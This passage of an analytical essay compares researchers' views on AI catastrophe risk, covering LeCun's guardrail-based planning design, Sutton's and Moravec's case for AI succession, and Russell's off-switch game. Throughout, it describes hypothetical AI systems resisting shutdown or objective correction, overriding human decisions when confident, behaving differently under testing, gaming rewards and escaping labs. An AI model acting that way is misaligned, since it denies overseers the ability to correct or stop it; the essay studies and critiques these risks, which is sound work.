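Russell's robot gives no weight to reasons against interfering (a *c* of zero, in the notation of the earlier shutdown example), and LeCun is saying that engineers will make that weight large. The shutdown experiments with existing models partly support this, since one clear instruction ended the resistance.

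But his reply weakens his 2023 claim that machines would have to be *specifically designed* to take over, and that people will obviously design them not to. If Russell's robot needs safeguard terms to keep it away from the button, then leaving them out is enough to cause the dangerous behavior, without anyone designing it in. LeCun's remark in the Fortune interview about the agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 has the same problem. He blamed leaky sandboxes and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, but Russell's coffee robot would also be doing what it was asked to do.

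### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun's case depends heavily on the safeguard terms. He laid out a design for them in a June 2022 position paper and now calls it objective-driven AI. According to Digital Watch, he says future systems will have built-in guardrails.

Such a system would work in a loop.

1. It turns what its sensors record into a compact description of the present situation, *s*₀.
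2. A component called the actor proposes a series of actions, *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on.
3. The world model *f* predicts the situation that each action would lead to, so that *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).
4. A cost function scores the predicted events. One part, *T*, measures how far the final situation falls short of the task. The other part, *G*, consists of guardrail costs, which engineers fix in advance and which rise steeply if any predicted situation involves harm. Over *n* steps the total is *T*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ).
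5. The actor revises its proposal and the system predicts and scores again, until it finds the series with the lowest total.
6. The system carries out the first action or two, observes what actually happened, and goes back to the beginning.

For step 3, LeCun favors a design called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which predicts an abstract description of the future instead of every pixel. For example, a driver approaching a junction needs to know where the other cars will be in three seconds, but the exact pattern of the leaves behind them is unpredictable and doesn't matter.

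Take a household robot that someone has asked for coffee while a toddler plays in the hallway. Its task cost is the number of seconds it needs. Its guardrail cost is 10,000 times the predicted probability of bumping into the child. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Time | Chance of hitting the toddler | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down the hallway | 20 s | 5% | 520 |
| Around through the garden | 60 s | 0.1% | 70 |
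| Wait until the toddler has left | 180 s | 0% | 180 |

The robot goes through the garden. It did not learn this from examples, and no wording of the request can remove the penalty. This is an advantage over a language model. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but fine-tuning uses a sample of the things people might type, and users keep finding prompts outside that sample. A guardrail cost applies to every plan the system considers, including plans for situations that no engineer foresaw.

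Suppose the search finds a fourth plan: shutting the toddler in a bedroom and then taking the hallway. It takes 35 seconds and carries a 0.1 percent risk of a bump, so its total is 45, which beats the garden plan. The guardrail has worked as designed, but the child is shut in a room. LeCun would add a term against confining people. That term might stop the robot from closing a stair gate, so somebody would have to add an exception, which might allow other harmful plans. Critics such as Russell argue that writing down everything people care about is the unsolved problem, and that a more capable planner makes it harder because it finds more plans that nobody ruled out.

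The guardrails also depend on the part of the system that learns. The description *s* is a long list of numbers that a network has learned to produce, and none of them is labeled "toddler". To compute the cost, engineers need another trained component that recognizes a child in those numbers, and it can make mistakes. JEPA makes this a little worse, since a world model that discards details may discard one that matters for safety. If the toddler is under a blanket and the world model predicts a pile of laundry, the hallway has a cost of 20 and the robot goes that way. The search will also tend to favor plans whose danger the model underestimates, which is a problem for Bengio's planned agent as well.

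The two designs are surprisingly similar, since both agents predict the results of their actions and check them against a safety goal as well as the user's goal. Bengio thinks this will take new mathematics and isn't sure it will be ready in time, while LeCun treats it as engineering. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who examined the position paper in 2023, sided with Bengio, arguing that LeCun says where the fixed cost functions would go in the system but not which ones would make a very capable system safe.

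LeCun answers that people manage without a perfect list. Lawmakers have been writing imperfect rules for thousands of years and revising them when somebody finds a loophole. This describes well how societies deal with tax evaders, who are about as clever as the tax inspectors and have to live in the same society. It is less reassuring for a system that can find loopholes faster than people can close them, or that predicts the next revision will interfere with its task. Unless a guardrail covers that case too, the system has a reason to prevent the revision.

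### Jet engines and second attempts

LeCun expects engineers to improve AI guardrails and doesn't claim that the first set will be complete. He compared this with aviation in Paris, saying that asking now how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built one yet, and turbojets later became extremely reliable. In Seoul he went further and said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

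The comparison with jet engines supports LeCun in one way, because safety work on a technology that doesn't exist may well focus on the wrong problems. Engineers learned much of what they know about jet safety from real engines, and nobody could have written a jet safety manual in 1930.

But engineers could learn from jet failures because each one did limited damage. An engine can blow up on a test stand without hurting anyone, and even a crash leaves most people unharmed and wreckage to examine. If an AI system takes control permanently, nobody can revise the design. Tests may also reveal less about an AI model than about an engine, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in use.

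Repeated improvement lowers the risk from later generations of superhuman systems but not from the first. Suppose the first generation has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and engineers halve the risk with every generation after it. The risks of 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on add up to nearly 10 percent, about twice the first. For the total to stay below the 0.01 percent that people attribute to LeCun, the first generation would need a risk of no more than about one in 20,000. Engineers would have to achieve that with what they had already learned from weaker systems.

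LeCun's case relies heavily on gradual progress. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, he thinks engineers will find failures while they are small and fix them before they become large. This approach would fail only if some problem stayed hidden until a system was too powerful for engineers to stop. Hinton and Bengio think deception is such a problem.

In aviation, regulators certify engines before any passenger flies, and LeCun's call for safety standards fits with that practice. In 2023 he opposed regulation that would stall AI development and said it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". These views are consistent if the danger begins when a company sells a product. If a system could escape from the laboratory testing it, rules for products would come too late.

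LeCun also argues that good AI will stop bad AI. In the 2019 discussion, he said that a machine built only to neutralize a malicious superintelligence would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. In the TIME interview, he defended Facebook's systems for detecting hate speech. Such filters show that AI can police AI at enormous scale. They also miss some posts, which a social network can tolerate, but a defense against engineered viruses would have to be much more reliable, and the attacker would choose the time and the weapon. Above all, the defending AI must itself be trustworthy, which depends on its guardrails working, so the argument can't be a reason to expect guardrails to work. The argument is stronger against criminals who misuse AI, because the defenders would probably have more computers.

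### From Meta to AMI Labs

In the spring of 2023, LeCun thought his views on AI risk were fairly close to those of his old colleagues Bengio and Hinton. He told Scott Aaronson on Facebook that neither of them believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson answered that Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and that Hinton had called extinction "not inconceivable". Within months both were warning of a substantial risk, so most of the gap between them and LeCun arose because they changed their views.

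LeCun's view of the danger has barely changed since 2022. He still expects the design in the position paper to keep AI safe, and he still argues that warnings do harm. In 2023 he accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers, and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he says that talk of extinction is "extremely destructive" and is making some high school students depressed. That may be true, and it is a reason to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on the probability of catastrophe, because an accurate warning would frighten teenagers too.

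LeCun's forecast for human-level AI seems to have moved closer. In 2023 he told the BBC that AI would take years, if not decades, to surpass people, but in a later talk summarized by Digital Watch, he said human-level AI was possible in five to ten years. Hinton and Bengio raised their estimates of the risk when their forecasts shortened, but LeCun did not. This suggests that his confidence doesn't rest mainly on human-level AI being far off, since he should then be more worried now. A shorter forecast would leave his estimate unchanged only if he already thought catastrophe was very unlikely even with human-level AI, and that likelihood depends on the guardrails and on engineers having time to correct them.

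In 2024, when LeCun worked for Meta, PC Gamer remarked that his attitude was what one would expect from a company with so much "skin in the AI game". According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, he has since left after twelve years there, seven of them as chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models. He describes its work as AI for the physical world rather than for language, and says he worries more about large companies shaping regulation to suit themselves than about extinction.

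LeCun has said the same things since leaving Meta, which is modest evidence that he wasn't merely repeating the company's line. He now has a different interest in the answer, because AMI Labs will do well if language models disappoint and customers trust machines that plan and act in the physical world, and he predicts both.

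## Richard Sutton, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Hans Moravec: replacement by AI as a welcome outcome

The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University expected machines to outgrow their makers and looked forward to it, whereas LeCun expects engineers to keep them under control. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring have taken its place. The machines work for people for a while, then, like grown children, seek their own fortunes while their aged parents "silently fade away". Moravec thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about people, perhaps even how individual minds worked.

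He also imagined a way for people to join the machines. A robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain one thin layer at a time with a program that simulates it, while the patient stays awake and checks that nothing feels different. The resulting person is arguably both a successor and a human being. "Replacement" can therefore mean that people die out or that they turn into something else, and those who welcome it don't always say which they mean.

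In *Robot* (1999), Moravec described how people might fade away. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern animals displaced most of the slightly less efficient southern marsupials. He expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, because robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford them. If a farmer earns $3,000 a year from a field and an AI company offers $100,000 to cover it with solar panels, the landlord rents to the company. If this happens everywhere, food becomes too expensive for anyone who lives on wages, even without any violence.

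Moravec thought governments could tax the robots' output to support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. But he did not think it would be terrible for that arrangement to end. He considered the machines humanity's best chance of a long-term future and advised people "to bow out when we can no longer contribute".

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton set out his argument for succession in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The interview is titled *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* because Sutton also doubts that large language models will lead to full intelligence. His argument for succession has four steps, none of which depends on robots bidding for farmland.

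1. No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. Patel accepted all four steps.

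The first step explains why nobody will stop AI development. In the slides for an older talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton wrote that there is too much value in AI, and there are too many independent actors, for anyone to forbid or control it. The fourth step is Hinton's point that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. Sutton and Hinton therefore largely agree about where AI is heading, but only Hinton is worried about it.

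But "inevitable" is too strong. Countries that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shows that the world can give up a technology without a world government. That case was much easier, since cheap substitutes existed and the chemicals had little military value. In his slides, Sutton gives human-level AI only a 90 percent chance of ever arriving, partly because people might destroy themselves first. If each of the other three steps has a 95 percent chance, given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 0.90 × 0.95³, or about 77 percent. That would still be a remarkable forecast, but it leaves almost one chance in four of a different outcome.

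The same slides must predate 2016, because they project that a computer will become world champion at Go in 2025. They give a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040. Sutton repeated both figures when he won the Turing Award in 2025. By July 2026, he had lowered the first to 10 percent and kept the second at 50 percent, according to 金 (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, which reports his remarks at a conference in Shanghai. There he was forecasting when people would deeply understand intelligence, which he regards as the way to build it.

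All these are probabilities that AI arrives. Sutton doesn't seem to have published a probability of catastrophe.

### Stars, planets, life and design

Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming what he predicts. He told Patel that humans have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves, and that building a mind would be a triumph of that effort. He then asked listeners to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Living things, he said, are replicators, and parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, whereas designers who understand a mind can change it deliberately. AI systems would then go on to design other AI systems. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends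 that people meet this stage "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Today's neural networks don't fit the distinction between replicating and designing, because their weights come from training rather than from a designer. Sutton favors this approach, and his slides recommend "meta-design", in which people settle only the general principles and leave the rest to computation and data. This may produce a mind that its makers understand no better than parents understand a newborn. If the age of design is better than the age of replicators because designers understand what they make, people have not yet entered it.

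### Why he thinks control is the wrong aim

At a conference in Toronto in 2023, Sutton argued that it is arrogant to assume human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He suggested that people might come to regard some AI systems as citizens with their own aims, and live with them as they do with neighbors they disagree with. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, a report on the session, notes that he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, which he would not let choose their own goals.

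Sutton puts the objection more harshly in his slides, under the heading "The enslavement problem". He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He writes that slavery is wrong and also fails in the long run, because "super-intelligent slaves" would be super-intelligent adversaries. He proposes sharing power through legal, political and cultural institutions, and asks people to begin by losing their sense of entitlement. He told IBM that people should raise AI as they raise children, with compassion and fairness, and that treating AI as an enemy risks building systems with every reason to resist.

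By Sutton's own definition, though, a machine is a slave only if somebody overrides its will. Most of the researchers he criticizes aim to shape what an AI system wants, so that it never has to be forced. Training a mind to enjoy serving may be objectionable for other reasons, but it doesn't create the resentful adversary he warns about.

The warning is also hard to reconcile with his optimism. In an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?*, Sutton said it was "quite likely" that people will discriminate against AI, denying that it feels pain or has goals and keeping it subservient, until they learn better. If AI systems become superintelligent before then, his own premises imply a conflict with a much more capable opponent. To put the risk near zero, he would have to think that people will reform in time or that the AI will be patient.

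Sutton has little sympathy for colleagues who warn of such conflicts. "The doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown," he said in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. He most fears that AI will become a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he is disappointed with researchers who help to demonize their own field. He does, however, refuse to work on military systems, and he says nobody should be eager to build AI that projects force. On the podcast he also granted that fear at least gets the public to pay attention, though he considers it unnecessary.

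Sutton also objects on political grounds. In a lecture covered by the National University of Singapore in *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that many calls for safety are really calls for centralized control, and that central authorities may abuse their power or slow everything down. He called the arrival of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" and said it was several decades away. He said the dangers come from people, so it is better to change the world in which AI systems operate until cooperation comes naturally to them.

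Bengio also fears a dictatorship, but taking that danger seriously doesn't require accepting that cooperation solves the danger from AI. People cooperate largely because they need one another. Moravec's landlord and solar company cooperate with each other, but not with the people who can no longer buy food, because those people have nothing to offer them.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who debated Sutton in Toronto, offered a different reassurance, saying that the historical record contains virtually no case of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That may be true of deliberate extermination, but the moa, a giant flightless bird, died out within about two centuries of people settling in New Zealand, and its hunters were only after food. Hinton's warning doesn't depend on AI being malicious either.

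### Barto's cautions

Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, is more worried about how companies build AI. After the award he told the Financial Times that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice, and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. He thought business incentives had pushed aside the habits other engineers developed for limiting harm. When the Associated Press asked both men about AI's threat to humanity, Sutton dismissed the concerns as overblown. Barto disagreed, saying people have to be aware of unexpected consequences.

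His caution comes from reinforcement learning, the method they developed together. Designers of these systems hope that an agent earning the reward will be doing what they want. In the second edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Barto and Sutton warn that agents can find unexpected ways to collect reward, some of them dangerous. They compare this with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. They recommend methods from control engineering, a field with long experience of keeping machines within safe limits while they adapt.

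Sutton and Barto both signed this passage, so Sutton accepts that a reward can go wrong. He seems to see this as an ordinary engineering problem that future AI citizens won't have, whereas Barto doesn't trust today's companies to handle it. Barto hasn't called extinction likely or given a probability, and his bridge comparison isn't enough to count him as an ally of Hinton.

### Schmidhuber's curious machines

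Jürgen Schmidhuber has predicted in interviews and essays over many years that curious, self-improving AI will spread from Earth into the solar system and, over millions of years, through the galaxy, because space holds most of the matter and energy and suits robots far better than people. He expects humans to play no significant role in this expansion. In *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay for Scientific American, he told readers not to think of humans as the crown of creation and to see civilization as an important step, but not the last one, on the universe's path toward greater complexity.

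Schmidhuber doesn't expect the machines to wage war on people. He argues that beings are most interested in those who share their goals, which is why politicians watch other politicians and children watch other children. He told the Guardian in 2017 that superintelligent AI would mostly be interested in other superintelligent AI, and about as interested in people as people are in ants.

In work that began around 1990, Schmidhuber proposed making a system curious by rewarding it for its progress in learning. If the system needs *L* bits to describe what it has observed, and only *L*′ bits after some learning, its reward is *L* − *L*′. A recording of static from an untuned television that took 1,000 bits still takes 1,000 after learning, because noise has no pattern, so the reward is zero. A melody might go from 1,000 bits to 300 as the system discovers the repeats, for a reward of 700. If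 the melody is played again, the system saves no more bits and the melody becomes boring.

Schmidhuber has said that AI will be fascinated by life and by its own origins in human civilization, at least for a while. Eight billion people would be a rich source of patterns. But by the formula, they would stop being rewarding, like the melody, once the AI had learned whatever it could from them, so curiosity might protect them only until then. Curiosity also doesn't imply kindness, since researchers often harm the laboratory mice they study.

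After that, people's survival depends on AI being indifferent to them, which may be enough. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the whole solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving this planet alone. Even a very slight preference for human survival would make it do so.

However, the machines will start out on Earth, and at first nearly all their resources will be here. Their first mines, factories and power stations will compete with nearby residents for land and electricity. People don't hate ants, but they pour concrete over anthills when they want a parking lot. Schmidhuber's argument may be fairly good for AI in the distant future, but it is much weaker for the decades before the AI leaves, which is when Hinton and Bengio expect the danger.

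Schmidhuber doesn't seem to have stated a probability of AI catastrophe either. He told Forbes in 2023 that people should be more afraid of hydrogen bombs, a technology more than half a century old, than of AI. Like LeCun's remark about a nuclear holocaust, this comparison can't be turned into a percentage.

### Seventy percent, and three verdicts

Someone who reports a low probability of catastrophe may think that AI will probably not replace humanity, or may think that it will and that this is fine. Readers cannot tell which when a newspaper prints only the probability.

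Two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give a 70 percent chance that AI, or people merged with AI, will replace humanity as the leading power on Earth. Anna counts 90 percent of such outcomes as catastrophic, and Ben counts 5 percent. Anna's stated probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.70 × 0.90, or 63 percent, and Ben's is 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5 percent. Their figures differ by a factor of 18 because they judge the outcomes differently, though they agree about what is likely to happen.

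The table uses invented probabilities to show one way this could happen. Anna counts any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe, while Ben counts only mass killing. Carla agrees with both of them about the facts but sets the threshold at the disappearance of people, even if it is peaceful.

| How replacement turns out | Probability | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented humans lead | 7% | Fine | Fine | Fine |
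| AI leads, people live comfortably | 38.5% | Catastrophe | Fine | Fine |
| AI leads, people gradually die out | 21% | Catastrophe | Fine | Catastrophe |
| AI kills people | 3.5% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| **Stated probability of catastrophe** | | **63%** | **3.5%** | **24.5%** |

All three might raise the 70 percent if they learned that an AI system had escaped from its laboratory. That news would give Anna and Ben no reason to agree more about what counts as a catastrophe, because that depends on what is worth keeping.

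Moravec belongs in Ben's column, and might call even some of the third row a success. Sutton is harder to place. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, he was asked whether humans will become irrelevant if his new laboratory succeeds. He answered, "I don't think that's true at all," and said he expected the world to become more exciting for them. In older slides, he wrote that conventional humans will inevitably be less important. The two remarks are compatible, and together they suggest that he mostly expects the outcomes in the first two rows.

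If catastrophe includes humanity permanently losing control over its future, the outcome in the second row is a catastrophe. Sutton calls succession inevitable, so under that definition he gives one of the highest probabilities of the scientists discussed here, leaving aside the part of succession that goes to augmented humans. But if a survey asked him for his p(doom), his answer would probably still be one of the lowest.

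### Whether inevitability is a reason to be glad

Even if succession by AI is inevitable, it doesn't follow that it is good, or even that people should stop trying to delay it. Death is inevitable too, and most people still try to postpone it. If succession came in 2140 instead of 2040, billions of people would live out their lives first. Sutton's four steps include no time limit, so someone can accept all of them and still campaign for a slower pace.

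If no one can prevent succession, effort is better spent on how it happens, and Sutton says that his four steps allow for both good and bad outcomes. He told Patel that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who likes things as they are. Patel replied with the example of Russia before the revolution, where someone might have agreed that the country needed change and still have wanted to know what kind. Sutton answered that people should try to make the future good, but should also recognize their limits and not feel entitled to a good outcome because they were here first. That may be sound advice about modesty, but it doesn't address what kind of change to expect.

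Sutton's most general reason for welcoming replacement by AI is that more intelligence makes the world better. He prefers to define intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and by that definition more of it is good only if the goals are good. In his slides, he compares AI to the splitting of the atom, which led to both power stations and bombs.

### Whether descent makes AI's values ours

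Moravec makes a machine takeover sound benign largely by describing the machines as our children. Sutton uses the comparison more carefully. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AI as humanity's offspring and celebrate its achievements or to regard it as alien and be horrified. But that choice affects only how people feel about an AI system, not how it behaves. Patel added that even real kinship wouldn't settle the matter, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were somebody's children.

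Human children resemble their parents partly because they inherit a body and brain adapted by evolution to living among people. Upbringing shapes what they inherit. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, in their home alongside their baby son. Over nine months she learned to obey many spoken commands but never to speak, and the boy began to copy her food barks. An AI system has less in common with a human baby than Gua had. Sutton may be right that showing compassion teaches it, but the evidence comes from children, who are born able to learn it.

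Today's AI systems inherit human traits mostly from human writing. Bengio considers this a danger, since the writers wanted to survive and control their circumstances, but the same text also carries human kindness and ideas of fairness. Sutton wants to replace such systems with ones that learn from their own experience, and he admires AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go without studying human games. An AI of that kind might be safer or more dangerous than a language model, but it would be less like humanity's child because it would inherit less from people.

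Sutton told Patel that a future AI could send out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then merge what they had learned. He warned that this could destroy the AI, because the imported knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that would change it. He thinks this will become a big concern for AI systems. It is also a problem for anyone who hands over power to an AI on the grounds that they raised it well, since its good values might not last.

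### People who never agreed

Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, and he told Patel that this was very important. This view is hard to reconcile with his four steps. The first is that nobody speaks for humanity, so nobody can consent on its behalf. If succession will happen whatever people want, it is not voluntary for those who don't want it.

Sutton's answer, of sorts, is that people never had control to begin with, and Daniel Faggella titled his episode with him on the podcast The Trajectory *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Sutton told Patel that most people have no say over who controls the atom bombs, and that citizens often feel they don't control their governments. He thinks it is rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way you want, and advises people to attend to their families and their own goals, over which they have more control.

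Most people have little power, but that seems a reason to give them more. People can object to being replaced without demanding control of the universe, since many of their goals, such as seeing their grandchildren grow up, depend on how succession goes. The comparison with generations also fails here. Parents don't consent to their children's strange values, but laws protect them as they grow old, and their children once depended on them and usually love them.

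It is easier to imagine individuals consenting. A person could agree to Moravec's operation, and if everyone did so freely, it would be hard to say who had been wronged. But people who declined would have to live alongside those who accepted and pay the same price for land.

### Hinton's side and the worthy successor

Hinton shares much of Sutton's forecast but doesn't welcome it, and he sides with humans rather than taking the point of view of the universe. In 2023 he told an interviewer that advanced intelligence might take over, adding, "It would mean the end of people," according to Goodyear's *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*. Around the same time, MIT Sloan reports, he said that people need some way to ensure that AI smarter than they are will still do things that are "beneficial for us".

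Sutton might call this the entitlement he wants people to lose. But Hinton's view can rest on the fact that billions of people exist, want to go on living, and would be harmed if they couldn't, even if humans aren't the best possible beings. The universe itself has no wishes that could outweigh theirs. If the successors have wishes, their interests need to be weighed along with those of the people they replace.

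Hinton and Sutton are closer in practice than this suggests, because Hinton's proposal for AI mothers also gives up human control. Hinton wants AI to be humanity's mother and Sutton calls it humanity's child, but under either view humans would depend on a more powerful AI caring about them, though Hinton insists that people build in that care first.

Other defenders of succession also set conditions. Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He requires it to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and values, and he doesn't want companies to race toward anything less. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for replacing humanity if the artificial beings would have better lives than people. Nick Bostrom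 has warned of a technologically advanced civilization with no conscious beings to enjoy it, which he compares to a Disneyland without children.

A defender of succession who sets such conditions can end up with a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone gives replacement a 70 percent chance and welcomes it only if the successors are conscious, which they consider 50 percent likely. They should put the chance of catastrophe at 35 percent, well above the 10 to 20 percent that Hinton tells audiences. They would also need a way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and no accepted test exists.

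People who want a worthy successor must also find out whether an AI is worthy before they hand over control. To be able to refuse an unworthy one, they have to keep control of AI systems far more capable than any today while they examine them. They therefore have a use for the research on control that Sutton considers misguided.

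## Concern from outside deep learning: Stuart Russell, Judea Pearl and Scott Aaronson

Stuart Russell works on the control problem that Sutton considers misguided. The textbook he co-wrote, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, treats AI as building rational agents. A rational agent has an objective and beliefs about the world, and it chooses the action it expects to serve the objective best. The definition covers neural networks, hand-written programs and kinds of agent nobody has invented yet. Russell's warning therefore doesn't depend on Hinton's ideas about how networks share knowledge, or on Bengio's about how training instils goals.

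### A good optimizer with an incomplete objective

Engineers usually write down an objective and build a machine that maximizes it. Russell thinks this method is wrong in principle, because people can't write down everything they care about, and the machine gives no weight to whatever they leave out.

Suppose a machine manages 100 units of water in a valley. If it sends *w* units to the fields, the harvest is worth 10√*w*. The rest flows down a stream past a village, where it is worth 10√(100 − *w*) to the people who drink and fish from it. The owners tell the machine to maximize the harvest and forget to mention the stream.

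| Water the machine can divert | Harvest | Stream | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| 60 units | 77 | 63 | 141 |
| 99 units | 99.5 | 10 | 109.5 |
| 100 units | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With weak pumps that move only 60 units, the machine looks successful because the total is almost the highest possible. With better pumps, it does more harm by pursuing the same objective. The last unit of water adds half a point to the harvest and takes ten points from the village.

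LeCun would say that the owners will see the stream shrinking and correct the objective. But a correction would lower the harvest, so a capable machine has a reason to prevent it, just as Russell's coffee robot had a reason to press the button.

Bengio worries about goals that nobody chose. In the valley, the owners chose the goal and the machine adopted it exactly. Solving Bengio's problem, by learning to give a neural network exactly the goal its developers intended, would therefore not solve Russell's.

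### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposed a remedy in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The Mindscape podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* describes it as teaching machines to learn what people want instead of telling them. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and has to infer them from people's behavior. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which human and machine share one payoff that only the human knows.

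*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, shows why the uncertainty matters. The machine can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let people switch it off. The irrigation machine, for example, might give its next plan a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
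- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Proposing the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, provided that people allow good plans and stop bad ones.

The machine does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the switch gives it information about its goal. Engineers therefore need no extra rule to stop it from disabling the switch, whereas LeCun's design puts a guardrail between the system and its goal.

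The main objection is that this incentive disappears as the machine learns. Suppose the machine estimates that the plan is good with probability *p*, and people make the wrong call with probability *e*. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and proposing is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so the machine defers only if 1 − *p*, its estimate of the chance that the plan is bad, is greater than *e*. At 60 percent confidence it defers to anyone who errs less than 40 percent of the time. At 99 percent it overrides people who err 5 percent of the time, because acting is worth 9.8 and proposing is worth 9.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the same point about a machine that is too certain and knows that its human is irrational.

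If the 99 percent is accurate, people are better off when the machine overrides them. But the machine calculated that figure itself. If it misread the villagers early on, it may become confident in the wrong preferences and ignore the people who could correct it. Russell's remedy and Bengio's Scientist AI both depend on the machine never being more confident than its evidence justifies.

Private information causes a similar difficulty. A machine that sees a crack in the dam may expect the villagers, who can't see it, to stop a necessary repair. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that in such cases even a machine that shares the human's goal may have reason not to defer. The machine always has an incentive to defer if the human knows everything it knows, but in some cases telling the human more makes it defer less.

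Other critics question whether there is anything for the machine to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, can't be measured on a common scale. If he was right, a person has no single "true" payoff for the machine to be uncertain about. I think this is a smaller problem for off switches than it sounds, since a person can object to a drained stream without ranking all their values. It matters more for a machine that has to decide on its own what a good future would be.

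*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, applies results from voting theory to a machine that serves many people, and warns that people may mislead it about what they want. If one flatmate likes 20 degrees and another 24, a thermostat that sets the average chooses 22. If the first flatmate pretends to like 16, it chooses 20. The paper considers a machine that learns from what people actually choose, so the flatmate would have to sit in the cold at 16 degrees to mislead it.

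### Russell's limit of one in 100 million

Russell doesn't seem to have published his own probability of catastrophe, and he usually refers to other people's. In a 2025 passage in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, for example, he cites the chief executives who say that the winner of their race has a significant chance of causing extinction. He told NDTV that one chief executive had said privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. In February 2026 he compared the race to Russian roulette and said that the head of each main company "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone (Fortune, 2026). The odds in Russian roulette are one in six, or 17 percent, but his comparison shouldn't be counted as an estimate.

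Russell does give a limit on acceptable risk. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, they should accept only a one in 100 million to one in a billion chance of extinction. He concludes that today's AI is "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He wants developers to prove that a system is below this limit before they deploy it.

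In a column on Russell's proposal, Tanit Koch compares a risk of one in 100 million with the one in ten that some chief executives acknowledge. The second figure is ten million times the first, but the first is a yearly risk and the second is a total. Finding the real gap requires spreading the 10 percent over the period it covers.

| Period for a 10 percent risk | Yearly risk | Multiple of one in 100 million | Multiple of one in a billion |
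|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 30 years | 0.35% | 350,000 | 3.5 million |
| 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 | 1 million |

Russell's multiple fits a 10 percent risk spread over a century. Hinton's answer on Newsnight, about 10 percent within ten years, would make it ten times larger. Almost no stated probability would meet either limit, except the asteroid comparison attributed to LeCun, which falls just within the higher one. Even the 0.01 percent that lists give as his estimate would be a hundred times over the limit if it referred to a century.

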